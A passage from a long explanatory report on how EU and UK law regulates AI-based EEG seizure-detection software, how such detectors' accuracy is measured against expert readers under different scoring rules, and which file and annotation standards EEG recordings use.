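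Human oversight means that the people in charge can understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The maker must take account of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, which is a risk for a nurse working alone at night with a monitor that has not sounded an alarm. The accuracy and robustness requirements are closer to what device makers already do. The maker must state the accuracy measures in the instructions and show that performance holds up against errors, faults and tampering, but as with the MDR, there is no minimum performance level.

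Hospitals have their own duties, which is unusual in device law. They must assign oversight to competent, trained staff and keep the logs for at least six months.

Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ordinary device assessment covers the AI requirements, so a maker does not need a separate assessment for them. Notified bodies for devices can carry it out if the national authority has checked certain competences, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The regulation assigns codes to the kinds of AI a body may assess, including one for machine learning on signals such as EEG. It is unclear whether enough bodies will qualify in time.

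### Which date applies to medical devices

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, sets the dates on which the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin to apply. The duties apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before, to AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, including medical devices. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain biometric systems, the date is 2 December 2027.

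Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, and IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, a note from a Portuguese technology institute, observes that some medical devices may fall under that annex. A rapid EEG product sold to rank patients in an emergency department could arguably be one of them. Under the Omnibus, such a product follows the assessment procedure for devices, but the wording could still be read as applying the earlier date. Makers can avoid this uncertainty by not claiming triage as a use.

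A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could matter to makers that supply state hospitals, if those count as public authorities. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then leave the algorithm alone, which is a poor incentive because this kind of software tends to improve with retraining.

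### The argument over double regulation

The dispute has centred on Annex I of the AI Act, which lists the product laws the Act works alongside in two sections. Products under Section A, including medical devices, must meet the AI Act's requirements directly. For products under Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the EU writes the AI requirements into each product's own law instead.

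Industry wanted medical devices in Section B. The trade association MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of pathology software for detecting cancer, whose maker must already demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product on the market and manage its safety over its lifetime. The association argues that a separate pathway for the AI part would repeat these requirements without adding any useful checks. The cost of repeating them matters because about 90% of Europe's more than 38,000 medical technology companies are small or medium-sized, according to the European Commission.

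Parliament sided with the industry in March 2026, and patient campaigners objected. In *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines and patient safety, warned that AI devices would keep the high-risk label but "would no longer be subject to meaningful high-risk obligations". The group did not accept that copying the requirements into device law would make up for this.

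The final deal, on 7 May, left medical devices in Section A and moved only machinery. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany, and says the outcome was not the one the association had sought. The association did get a requirement that the Commission specify, by 2 August 2027, which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already gives equal or better protection, provided that overall protection does not fall.

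MedTech Europe has a good case on risk management, quality systems and technical documentation, because a notified body already examines them all and a second set of documents would reveal few extra faults. Its case is much weaker on training data and logs. A clinical evaluation can show that a detector works on the patients tested without revealing who was missing from its training set, and a small test tends to miss poor accuracy in groups that were barely represented. Health Action International's fear that a move to Section B would remove the safeguards is harder to judge. For machinery, the Omnibus obliges the Commission to write matching AI requirements into the sector's own law by August 2028, so the move need not leave a gap. But patients would depend on the Commission doing the same for medical devices, well and on time.

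For clinicians, the dispute is partly about their own workload, because the duties of oversight fall on hospital staff. A hospital with no one to read EEGs at night can't meet those duties by formally assigning the role to someone. But the AI Act's human oversight requirement would give some legal force to the neurologist's supervision that Kahlon and colleagues make a condition of using EEG software.

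### The proposed revision of the device regulation

The argument is not over, because the Commission had already proposed another way to settle it in a revision of the MDR and of the parallel regulation on laboratory tests, published on 16 December 2025. An evaluation had found weaknesses that limit the supply of devices and hold back innovation (European Commission, 2025). Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD, a large notified body, told RAPS that the device rules would take precedence over the AI Act and that the AI requirements would in effect move into Annex I of the MDR, which holds its general safety requirements. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, the Commission would have to update that annex with the AI Act in mind. The revision would bring back the arrangement that the Omnibus negotiators had turned down.

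The proposed reform would also change how notified bodies work. In *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the consultant Marcelo Trevino lists looser classification for certain devices, an end to fixed five-year recertification, special routes for breakthrough products and predictable timelines for assessment. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) amend Annex VIII, which contains Rule 11, so the classes given above may change. Software moved down to class I would no longer need a notified body, and without third-party assessment it would also no longer be high-risk under the AI Act.

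The European Parliament's health committee approved the Commission's proposed revisions to the MDR and IVDR largely unchanged, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) announced a vote of the full Parliament for December 2026. The member states adopted their negotiating position on 8 December, according to *Medizinprodukte* by TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies. The association warned the same day of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements. Some of its members earn fees from such checks, which is a reason for caution about its motives but does not make the warning wrong. Luxembourg's government supported the ministers' agreement, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on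 Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026).

Parliament and the member states still have to agree on one text. Until they do, the current MDR remains in force and device makers must plan for August 2028, although a different law may impose the duties they are preparing for.

### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in the United Kingdom. Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which implemented the EU directives that the MDR has since replaced. Northern Ireland applies the MDR.

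A maker of seizure detection software can sell it in Great Britain under either a UKCA mark or a CE mark. For the UKCA mark, a British approved body does the work of a notified body. Under the dates the government set in 2023, Great Britain accepts CE marks under the MDR until 30 June 2030, and those under the old directives until 30 June 2028 at the latest. In 2025 the MHRA said it would consult on accepting CE marks indefinitely. With either mark, the maker registers the device with the MHRA, and a foreign company appoints a UK representative. The CE mark is the obvious choice for most companies that sell across Europe because it avoids a second assessment.

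The older law has no Rule 11, but its rule for diagnostic equipment puts devices that monitor vital processes, such as central nervous system activity, in class IIb if changes could put the patient in immediate danger. The bedside alert is therefore in the same class as under the MDR. A spike finder might fall to class I, which requires no outside assessment, if its output were not decisive for the diagnosis. The MHRA has said since 2022 that it intends to put more software in higher classes.

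The MHRA also plans to rely on approvals from Australia, Canada, the United States and the EU, so that devices cleared there reach British patients sooner. American clearances are harder to rely on, because a device may have been cleared as equivalent to an earlier device, called the predicate, that was never sold in Britain. An MHRA reviewer would do better to rely on the clinical data in the file than on the finding of equivalence.

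The MHRA runs the AI Airlock, a regulatory testing programme that began in 2024, for products that fit the existing rules badly. Companies work with the regulator, approved bodies and the health service on what evidence a new kind of AI device needs, and try out ways of producing it. Taking part does not give a product approval. The first group included Philips software that helps to write radiology reports and a system for monitoring the performance of AI in hospitals, but no seizure detector. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise it on a new framework for AI in health care.

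The EU's AI Act does not apply in Great Britain. A company that sells the same software in both markets will probably still include the logs and oversight functions required by the Act, but British hospitals won't have the legal duties that EU hospitals have under it.

### What the public can read

The three systems differ most in what an outsider can find out about a device's evidence.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
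|---|---|---|---|
| Public record of the device | FDA's 510(k) database | EUDAMED, the EU device database | MHRA's register |
| Public summary of the evidence | For most clearances, written by the maker | Only for class III and implanted devices | None required by the MHRA |
| Who reviews the full file | FDA | Notified body, for class IIa and above | Approved or notified body, for class IIa and above |

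Anyone can use the summaries on the FDA's website to check and criticise Ceribell's test results, including the narrow miss in its most premature babies. Europe has no equivalent document for class IIa or IIb products. Registration in EUDAMED, compulsory since May 2026, lets the public look up a device's class and certificate but not the studies behind them. The AI Act won't change this, because its public database covers the Annex III uses and leaves out medical devices.

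The class assigned under Rule 11 also determines how much evidence is made public. If a notified body puts a seizure alert in class III, the maker must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance that the notified body has validated, a stronger document than a 510(k) summary. In class IIb, the same evidence is shared only among the maker, the notified body and the authorities. A European hospital can look for journal articles, ask the maker for the clinical evaluation report, which the maker may refuse to provide, or read the instructions for use, which must state the device's performance. If the product is also sold in the United States, the FDA's website is often the best public source, provided that the hospital checks that it is buying the American version.

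## How accuracy is measured against expert readers

Ceribell's software agreed with expert readers on about 94% of seizure episodes at its lowest alert level, according to the FDA's summary of the device's 2025 clearance (FDA, 2025). That figure depends on whose reading the testers counted as correct (the reference standard) and what they counted as a match between the software's marks and the experts'. Either choice can change a result by tens of percentage points, even with the same software.

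### Whose reading counts as correct

Ceribell used a blinded majority vote, in which a seizure entered the reference if two of its three neurologists agreed on it. Innolitics (2025) describes the same method for the infant version, with paediatric neurologists. Voting is quick and prevents readers from influencing one another, but it records close calls as firm answers. If only one expert sees a seizure, the reference is "no seizure", and a detection by the software in the same stretch counts as a false positive.

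The recordings came from hospitals using Ceribell's own ten-electrode headband, so the experts could judge only what those electrodes picked up. If a seizure occurred in a part of the brain that the headband does not cover, both the experts and the software would miss it, and it would not count as an error. "Positive percent agreement", the term in the FDA file, therefore describes the result better than "sensitivity" does.

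For their contest, Dan and colleagues also had three neurophysiologists mark the recordings independently, but where the three differed, they discussed the case until they agreed. Discussion lets a reader who missed a brief seizure correct the mistake. In *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, which compares scoring methods for newborns, Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025) point out that discussion is also laborious and that a few members can dominate a panel. Every patient in the contest had at least one seizure with outward signs on video and a visible change in the EEG, which probably made the panel's task easier than it would be with the silent seizures of intensive care.

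Many studies of newborns use only the stretches of recording on which all expert readers agree. This makes the reference very trustworthy but the test unrealistically easy.

The easiest reference to obtain is the report the hospital has already written. *Real-world evaluation of an automated EEG spike detection software* (Cook, Auwal and colleagues, 2026) compared Persyst 15's spike detection with the existing reports on 484 routine EEGs from the Walton Centre in Liverpool. For each EEG, a physiologist had written a factual report and a senior clinician had then written the final clinical one. The physiologists reported spikes in 62 recordings. The clinicians rejected nine of these and added none. At the default setting, the software's sensitivity was 75.8% (47 of 62) against the physiologists' reports and 81.1% (43 of 53) against the clinicians', although its output was the same both times.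 Of the nine recordings the clinicians rejected, the software had flagged four and appeared to have missed five.

A clinical report reflects ordinary practice and makes large studies affordable. But its author is answering a colleague's question and may not list every doubtful spike. The senior clinicians in Liverpool had also read the physiologists' reports before writing their own, so the close match between the two sets of reports is weak evidence that independent readers would agree.

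Testers can also compare a device's results with the patient's diagnosis instead of an expert's reading of the same EEG. Cook and colleagues describe a 2022 study of 30 patients with epilepsy and 30 with non-epileptic attacks, all diagnosed by video-EEG, which records the attacks themselves. The researchers tested software on a separate 20-minute EEG from each patient, and all of these EEGs contained sharp waves that might or might not be epileptic. Persyst 14 flagged all 30 patients with epilepsy and 29 of the 30 without it, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 3.3%. When a human expert checked its marks, specificity rose to 96.7% and sensitivity fell to 76.7%.

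This reference is the most robust for spike software, because doctors look for spikes to diagnose epilepsy. But a few people without epilepsy have genuine spikes, and a program loses points for marking them. The reference is of little use for testing a bedside seizure detector, which has to show what the brain is doing now, whatever the diagnosis.

Sometimes the software influences the reference. In a 2024 study that Cook and colleagues summarise, three epileptologists reviewed spikes that they had missed but either of two programs had found, and added the ones they accepted to the reference. This was reasonable, because experts do overlook spikes in long recordings. But they rechecked only the places a program had marked, which could raise that program's precision but not lower it. Holberg did something similar when it measured the precision of autoSCORE 2.0's markers. Its experts saw each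 marker with its label and decided whether to keep it, and seeing a label may make a reader more likely to agree with it.

### How often experts disagree

The simplest measure of agreement is a percentage, which is flattering when seizures are rare. Suppose two readers each mark 5% of a recording as seizure. If they placed their marks at random, they would still agree on 90.5% of it, because most of the recording would be blank for both. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

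κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two readers agree on 97% of the recording and would agree on 90.5% by chance, kappa is (0.97 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.68. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two readers.

*Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists* (Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues, 2021) found 97% agreement on seizures and status epilepticus. Eight technologists and five neurophysiologists independently read 1,528 recordings of 20 minutes each. The agreement may be less impressive than it looks, because few of the recordings may have contained a seizure.

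Expert readers agree well when the seizures are clear and the patients are similar. Two neurophysiologists classified 64 recordings from 16 patients who had undergone epilepsy surgery and reached a kappa of 0.889 on the presence of spikes (*Characteristics of electroencephalographic changes after hemispheric disconnection surgery*). In *Interictal and seizure‐onset scalp electroencephalographic patterns in malformations of cortical development*, readers of 34 EEGs agreed almost perfectly on the number of seizures, with an intraclass correlation of 0.96, but no better than chance on several rarer patterns, which had too few examples for a reliable estimate.

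Agreement is much lower for nonconvulsive status epilepticus, which is what intensive care doctors most want to rule out. In *Sensitivity and specificity of the Salzburg EEG criteria for nonconvulsive status epilepticus*, two raters applied the same published checklist to 469 EEGs and scored 107 of them differently (kappa 0.55). The most common disagreement, in a third of those cases, was over rhythmic slow waves. One rater saw a fluctuating rhythm, which the checklist counts towards possible status epilepticus, where the other saw only irregular slowing. Software for intensive care has to classify these same borderline patterns.

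For newborns, Kljajic and colleagues used annotations by three experts on recordings from 79 babies in Helsinki and 51 in Cork. Fleiss' kappa was 0.77 and 0.80, which researchers usually regard as strong agreement. But the experts disagreed about nearly as much of the recording time as they unanimously marked as seizure. In the Helsinki recordings, all three marked a seizure for 9.8% of the time, and only one or two did for another 8.6%. In Cork, the figures were 1.4% and about 1.2%.

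### How disagreement limits a score

In the Helsinki data, all three experts marked 9.8% of the recording time as seizure and exactly two marked another 2.8%, so a majority vote labels 12.6% as seizure. Measured against that majority, a program that marked only the time all three experts marked would have 100% precision but only 78% sensitivity. If it instead marked everything that any of the three marked, or 18.4% of the time, its sensitivity would be 100% and its precision 68%. Either program would appear to make many errors, even though it never contradicted all three experts at once.

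Expert readers are not 100% accurate. *Validating an SVM-based neonatal seizure detection algorithm* (2022) tested how well experts and software identified babies with more than 13 minutes of seizures in their worst hour, as judged by consensus. The experts had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 92%, and the software had 79% and 100%. If a program scores much higher than experts do on unselected recordings, that is a reason to check whether its testers excluded disputed cases.

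It is fairer to ask whether the software disagrees with experts more than they disagree with each other. Several tests are meant to answer this, and Kljajic and colleagues compared nine versions on simulated panels of 30 readers, some accurate and some deliberately poor. A good test should pass the accurate readers and fail the poor ones. The best version put the software in the place of each expert in turn and averaged the change in the panel's kappa. It scored between 0.96 and 0.99 on the researchers' scale, on which a test that passed everyone would score 0.656. A laxer version, which requires the software to match just one expert, scored about 0.66, almost the same as passing everyone.

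They then tried the methods on a real seizure detector for newborns, first published in 2019. It failed the best test because replacing an expert with the software could lower the panel's kappa by as much as 0.176, far more than the limit of 0.077. It passed a looser test that compared it with the majority opinion, and an earlier validation had found it non-inferior to experts by a different criterion. A hospital therefore can't use the claim that a detector is "as good as an expert" unless it knows which test the maker ran.

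The same problem affects spike detection. Cook and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which Persyst passed a "statistical Turing test" against three neurophysiologists, all trained at the same institute. Persyst detected 43.9% of the spikes that the individual experts had marked and made 1.65 false detections a minute. It could still pass because experts agree so little on single spikes. In a 2018 study with 35 neurologists, Persyst had more false positives than any of them at every setting.

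### Counting by the second or by the seizure

Testers need a rule for comparing the software's output with the reference. Sample scoring (also called epoch scoring) cuts the recording into short, equal pieces and checks each one. It is easy to compute and fits the way developers train neural networks. However, long seizures dominate the result, as Ziyabari, Shah and colleagues explain in *Objective evaluation metrics for automatic classification of EEG events* (2017). In their example, a recording contains one seizure of 1,000 seconds and two of 10 seconds. A program that finds only the long one has a sample sensitivity of 98%, though it misses two of the three seizures.

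Measured accuracy also depends on the length of the segments being scored. One study in Cook and colleagues' review tested Persyst 14's spike detection on half-hour excerpts from 30 long recordings. When the researchers scored each half hour as a whole, sensitivity was 95% and specificity 88%. When they scored the same excerpts in ten-second segments, sensitivity was 82% and specificity 96% to 99%, because most ten-second segments contain no spike.

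Sample scoring also allows accuracy to be summarised as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), a popular measure that combines sensitivity and specificity over all possible thresholds. Kljajic and colleagues simulated a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and its AUC stayed at 0.9 however rare they made the seizures. But when there are 50 seconds without seizure for every second of seizure, such a detector wrongly flags more than five seconds for each one it flags correctly, so its precision is about 15%. Most studies of newborns report the AUC, often without any other measure.

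Event scoring counts whole seizures. In its usual form, any overlap between a mark and a seizure counts as a hit, and a mark that touches no seizure is a false detection. This is closer to what a doctor wants to know, but it is lenient. A one-second mark in a ten-second seizure counts as a full hit, and so does a mark that continues for nine seconds after the seizure stops. Kljajic and colleagues point out that a program that marked an entire day as one seizure would find every real seizure and make at most one false detection.

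Ziyabari and colleagues proposed a compromise, time-aligned event scoring, which gives credit in proportion to the overlap between the detection and the expert's annotation. Other groups have set a time limit. Under one rule that Ziyabari and colleagues cite, a detection is correct only if it comes within two minutes of the seizure's start, and a later one counts as a false positive.

### SzCORE's scoring rules

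Results scored under such different rules can't be compared, which is why Dan, Pale and colleagues (2024), in *SzCORE*, proposed a common set. SzCORE is an open framework that fixes file formats and scoring rules for testing seizure detectors. It asks for both sample and event scores. For sample scoring, each piece is one second long, about as precisely as a human can mark a seizure, and it counts as seizure if at least half of it is. Event scoring has five default rules:

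| Rule | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap needed for a hit | Any, however short | Favours sensitivity |
| Tolerance before the seizure | 30 seconds | Software often picks up subtle changes before the marked start, and an early alert does no harm |
| Tolerance after the seizure | 60 seconds | The end of a seizure is hard to place |
| Merging | Events less than 90 seconds apart become one | Separate seizures seldom follow each other so closely |
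| Splitting | Events longer than 5 minutes become several | Longer seizures are exceptional and count as status epilepticus |

The tolerances exist because experts disagree about when a seizure begins. *Clinical translation of machine learning algorithms for seizure detection in scalp electroencephalography* (2024) points out that a claimed detection delay of a fraction of a second means little if the starting point is uncertain.

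The splitting rule also closes the loophole that Kljajic and colleagues describe, because it divides a mark that covers a whole day into 288 five-minute events, nearly all of which are false.

Dan and colleagues call their parameters "somewhat arbitrary if pragmatic". They expect that an alarm meant to bring a nurse to the bedside would need stricter timing, and that looser rules would be enough for software that reviews finished recordings. Users may change the parameters, but their results then lose the comparability that SzCORE was meant to provide.

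The rules affect some programs and patients more than others. *Importance of methodological choices in data manipulation* (2023) found that false positives occur mostly around seizures, where the tolerance can keep them from being counted as errors. The effect of merging varies between collections. When Mohammadi and Zarei (2026), in *RobustSeiz*, applied SzCORE to test recordings from Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia, the 469 seizures that experts had marked became 340 events, while the count in a collection from Siena stayed at 47. On the Temple recordings, SeizureTransformer, the program that won the contest, had an F1 score of 0.62 by event and 0.46 by sample. If a patient in intensive care had a short seizure every minute or so, merging would join the whole series into one long event, which the splitting rule would then cut up, and the resulting count would have little to do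 with how many seizures the patient had.

SzCORE's event score also does not measure delay. A detection in the last second of a four-minute seizure counts the same as one in the first. Mohammadi and Zarei therefore report separately how long after the marked start each detection came. They describe a mark that touches only the tolerance period as a hit, so software can get credit for a seizure during which it marked nothing. PyPI's *Library for measuring performance of time series classification*, the page for SzCORE's scoring software, gives a narrower rule, that a mark within the tolerance does not count as a false detection.

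### One seizure scored three ways

Suppose a seizure lasts 100 seconds. The software makes one 10-second mark during the seizure, from second 40 to second 50, and another that begins 45 seconds after the seizure ends.

| Scoring rule | Hits | False | Missed | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By sample, one second each | 10 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 50% |
| By event, any overlap, no tolerance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
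| By event, SzCORE defaults | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

In sample-based scoring, the software found 10 of the 100 seconds of seizure, and half of the 20 seconds it marked were wrong. In event-based scoring, the mark inside the seizure is a hit and the later one is a false detection. Under SzCORE, the later mark falls within the 60-second tolerance, so it does not count as a false detection. The two marks are 95 seconds apart, slightly too far for SzCORE to merge them. If the earlier mark had come 20 seconds later, SzCORE would have merged the two into one event, and the score would still have been perfect.

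The F1 scores of 17%, 67% and 100% are all correct. The sample score suits a developer who wants to know how closely the network follows the signal, and SzCORE's is better for a neurologist who will inspect the recording around each mark, because either mark would lead to the seizure. The software in this example is nearly useless for measuring how long the patient was seizing.

Testers must also decide how to weigh missed seizures against false alarms. F1 weights sensitivity and precision equally. *Clinical translation of machine learning algorithms for seizure detection in scalp electroencephalography* describes a contest score that starts with sensitivity and subtracts 2.5 for each false alarm per day and up to 7.5 more for using all 19 channels. Ziyabari and colleagues would put more weight on false alarms, because the intensive care clinicians they consulted overwhelmingly named a low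 false alarm rate as their most important condition for accepting such software.

### Seizure burden and the ACNS categories

Ceribell scores its software by seizure burden, at the ACNS levels of 10% ("frequent"), 50% ("abundant") and 90% ("continuous").

These percentages can't be interpreted without a time window. Ceribell's 2025 summary doesn't give one, but its 2019 detector sent its first alert after 30 seconds of seizure activity within five minutes, which is 10%. Rallies' *Ceribell AI Algorithm Seizure Burden Predicts 3.4x Higher Severe Disability Risk*, a short notice for investors about a study of 359 adults, also refers to a five-minute burden. With that window, "frequent" starts at 30 seconds of seizure, "abundant" at two and a half minutes and "continuous" at four and a half. Over an hour, the thresholds would be 6, 30 and 54 minutes. A 40-second seizure fills 13% of five minutes,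 enough for an alert, but about 1% of an hour.

Under this scoring, the 100-second seizure in the example above fills a third of a five-minute window and is classed as "frequent". The software's two marks add up to 20 seconds, or 7% of the window, which is below the lowest threshold, so it sends no alert. The seizure therefore counts as a miss, although SzCORE counted it as a perfect detection.

Ceribell's panel found 346 episodes at the 10% level, 143 at 50% and 68 at 90%, and the company tested the software against each level separately. Agreement was between 94% and 97% at all three levels, while false positives fell from 0.18 an hour at the lowest to 0.04 at the highest. Ceribell does not explain in the summary how closely an alert and an episode had to coincide to count as a match, so another maker could not reproduce the scoring from the public file, and a hospital cannot compare the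 figures with results scored under SzCORE.

Neonatal units usually express seizure burden as minutes of seizure per hour, and studies often report how well the software's hourly figures correlate with the experts'. *Validating an SVM-based neonatal seizure detection algorithm* reports a correlation of 0.89 with the expert consensus. Kljajic and colleagues warn that a high correlation shows only that the software's figures rise and fall with the experts', and that the amounts can still differ. In that study, the median total burden was 42 minutes by consensus and 28 minutes by software, so a doctor who based treatment on the software's total would have underestimated the burden by about a third. Kljajic and colleagues recommend also reporting the absolute difference.

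### One verdict per recording

The coarsest method scores each recording on a single question, such as whether it contains any spikes. This suits routine EEGs, where the doctor needs an answer about the patient, and diagnostic claims. Ceribell's Status Epilepticus Monitor, for example, gives one result per patient. It found all ten cases in its validation. Innolitics (2023) reports a specificity of 94%, but there were 21 false positives, about two for every true positive.

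When a program produces only marks, testers need a rule to turn them into a verdict, and the choice of rule can determine the measured accuracy. In its autoSCORE 2.0 submission, Holberg treated any recording with at least one spike marker as positive. Because encevis had marked all 80 recordings, its sensitivity was 100%, its specificity was 0%, and its precision was 61%, the share of recordings in which the experts found spikes. The FDA file gives autoSCORE a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 77% on the same recordings.

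The rule is stricter for longer recordings. Suppose a program makes false marks at random, averaging one an hour. Its specificity, the chance that a recording has no false marks, would be about 61% (e^−0.5) on a routine half-hour EEG and 5% (e^−3) on a three-hour one. Holberg's recordings came in segments of two to four hours.

autoSCORE was also built for this kind of question. It calculates a probability for the segment as a whole, and places a marker of a given type only if that probability passes a threshold. Encevis has no such step in the comparison. Holberg could have required several markers, or a minimum number per hour, before it called a recording positive, and encevis would almost certainly have had a specificity above zero, at some cost in sensitivity.

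Counting individual markers gives a much smaller difference. In an earlier study of routine EEGs, experts accepted 26% of encevis's spike markers and 39% of those from the previous version of autoSCORE, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The zero still matters, because when every recording has at least one marker, a doctor has to look at each marker to tell a normal EEG from an abnormal one.

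### Averaging patients or pooling seizures

After the counting, testers have to combine the results from many patients. They can pool them, adding up all the hits and errors to calculate one score, or score each patient and take the mean. Suppose one patient has 20 seizures, of which the software finds 18, with 2 false detections. A second patient has one seizure, and the software marks nothing. Pooling gives a sensitivity of 86% (18 of 21 seizures) and a precision of 90% (18 of 20 detections). Averaging by patient gives a sensitivity of 45%, the mean of 90% and zero.

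Precision for the second patient is zero divided by zero, so the testers must choose a value. Dan and colleagues set it to zero in their contest, which makes the average precision 45% as well. This penalises cautious programs, because a program that marks nothing for a patient gets the same precision as one that marks only false events. But it also prevents a program from improving its average by marking almost nothing. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on EEG tasks, likewise adds up the counts for each patient, takes an unweighted mean over 24 patients and gives a score of zero to a model that never detects a seizure.

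Averaging the results for each patient estimates what share of seizures the software would catch in the next patient. Pooling shows what share of all the seizures on a ward it would catch, but a few patients with very frequent seizures can determine the result. Averages are unstable when many patients have only one or two seizures, because a single missed seizure greatly changes a patient's score. Mohammadi and Zarei pooled their counts, and they warn that their figures are therefore not directly comparable with the contest's.

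The margin of error also depends on how many patients the seizures come from. On the Temple recordings, SeizureTransformer found 195 of 340 events, a sensitivity of 57%. If the 340 events were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about five points either way. But one patient's seizures tend to look alike, and software that misses one will often miss the others. Mohammadi and Zarei therefore calculated the interval by resampling the 43 patients instead of the events, and got 40% to 72%.

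## File formats and annotation standards for EEG

A detector can be scored only on recordings it can read, and each EEG manufacturer stores recordings in its own way. Persyst says its review program opens files from many manufacturers, but for some of them the hospital must also install the manufacturer's own software or a data reader. Hospitals often can't open each other's files. Lang, Winkler and colleagues write in *First Clinical Experiences with the New DICOM Neurophysiology Standard* that doctors therefore have to repeat EEGs when patients move to another hospital.

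### Why a detector can fail on another manufacturer's recordings

A detector can open a file but misread it. This is harder to notice than a file that won't open, because the only sign the hospital sees may be worse results.

EEG recordings differ considerably even among public datasets. Of the four that Dan and colleagues list, the Temple University Hospital dataset has 17 to 128 channels and sampling rates of 250 to 1,000 Hz, while the Siena dataset uses 512 Hz and the Leuven dataset 250 Hz. The datasets also differ in their reference electrodes and in the names and order of their channels.

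Suppose a network takes in 60 seconds of EEG at 256 samples a second, or 15,360 samples per channel. If it receives a recording made at 512 samples a second without resampling, those 15,360 samples cover only 30 seconds, and a discharge that repeats three times a second appears to repeat 1.5 times a second.

Inconsistent electrode names and channel orders cause errors. The electrode just above the left ear is T3 in the older naming system and T7 in the newer one, so a program that searches for T3 may not find it. Channel order matters because many networks identify a channel only by its place in the list. If one manufacturer lists the whole left side first and another alternates between left and right, the network will treat signals from one part of the head as if they came from another.

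The reference electrode affects every trace, because each channel is a difference between two voltages. With a reference near the left ear, a seizure close to that ear partly cancels out in the nearby channels and appears upside down in the distant ones. Differences in filtering are the hardest to correct, because no later step can restore slow activity that the amplifier or export program has removed.

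### What each standard fixes

Five standards deal with different parts of this problem.

| Standard | What it fixes | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| EDF and EDF+ | The signal file; EDF+ adds annotations and allows gaps | Its original authors, without a formal standards body |
| BIDS-EEG | Folders, file names and the description of each recording | A volunteer community of researchers |
| SCORE | The terms a reader uses in a clinical report | An international group of EEG experts |
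| HED-SCORE | Machine-readable versions of the SCORE terms, for labelling events | The open-source HED project |
| DICOM | Storage of the signal in hospital archives, linked to the patient | The DICOM Standards Committee, through its Working Group 32 |

The European Data Format (EDF) dates from 1992 and EDF+ from 2003. An EDF file begins with a plain-text header that gives each channel's name, scale, sampling rate and filter settings, followed by the voltages as 16-bit whole numbers. The names and filter settings are free text, so a valid file can have odd labels or a blank filter field. EDF is the closest thing to a common format, and most EEG programs can export it, although manufacturers generally still record in their own formats.

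BIDS-EEG extends the Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS), which began as a way to organise brain scans for research, to EEG. Each patient has a folder, and each recording has a small accompanying text file that must include the reference, sampling rate, mains frequency and any software filters. Detectors need these details, but they are often missing. Hospital EEG systems do not generally produce BIDS folders, so researchers have to build them after export.

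SCORE (Standardized Computer-based Organized Reporting of EEG) replaces free text in the clinical report with a fixed list of terms. The ILAE and the International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology (IFCN) have endorsed it, and studies have found that it makes reports more consistent. Holberg built reporting software on it before developing autoSCORE. But groups abbreviated the terms differently, which made their labels hard for software to use. HED-SCORE gives the terms a fixed structure within HED (Hierarchical Event Descriptors), a system of tags for events in brain recordings. According to HED, the latest release is 2.1.0, from June 2025. HED's *SCORE schema library* leaves out patient details and the continuous monitoring of newborns, so it is of limited use to developers of neonatal seizure detectors.

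### DICOM and the equipment manufacturers

Hospitals store X-rays and scans in the DICOM format. In 2018, an IFCN task force voted by a clear margin to make DICOM the common format for exchanging neurophysiology data (*DICOM's Neurophysiology Waveforms*, 2020). *Standardization of neurophysiology signal data* gives the main reasons: hospital archives already handle DICOM, and it can keep an EEG together with the patient's video, heart trace and scans. The American Clinical Neurophysiology Society had released its own standard in 1992 and a successor in 2008 (Winkler, *Achieving an Interoperable Data Format for Neurophysiology*), but manufacturers kept their own formats.

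Working Group 32 finished DICOM's first EEG part, *Supplement 217*, in July 2020. It covers routine EEG, sleep studies, and recordings of muscle activity and eye movements. Lang and colleagues describe its first clinical use, at Clinic Hietzing in Vienna. A program periodically fetched new recordings from the manufacturer's archive, converted them and stored them in the hospital group's central DICOM archive. Staff could then open them in encevis from the patient's electronic record. The clinic converted more than 3,000 routine EEGs and 200 long-term ones, with video and annotations, and the system needed little maintenance once it was running. When Lang and colleagues wrote in 2023, no other hospital in the group had adopted it.

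Manufacturers have been slow to adopt DICOM for EEG. DICOM's *WG-32* page lists their possible reluctance as a risk and proposes a free converter as the remedy. Nihon Kohden, a large Japanese manufacturer, co-chairs the group, and Persyst and GE Healthcare take part as observers. Natus and Cadwell, two other big EEG suppliers, are not on the attendance list in DICOM's *Minutes* (2024) for October. According to the same minutes, the group's other chair had asked 18 equipment manufacturers and eight drug companies for funding the previous month. Three had replied, one offering money.

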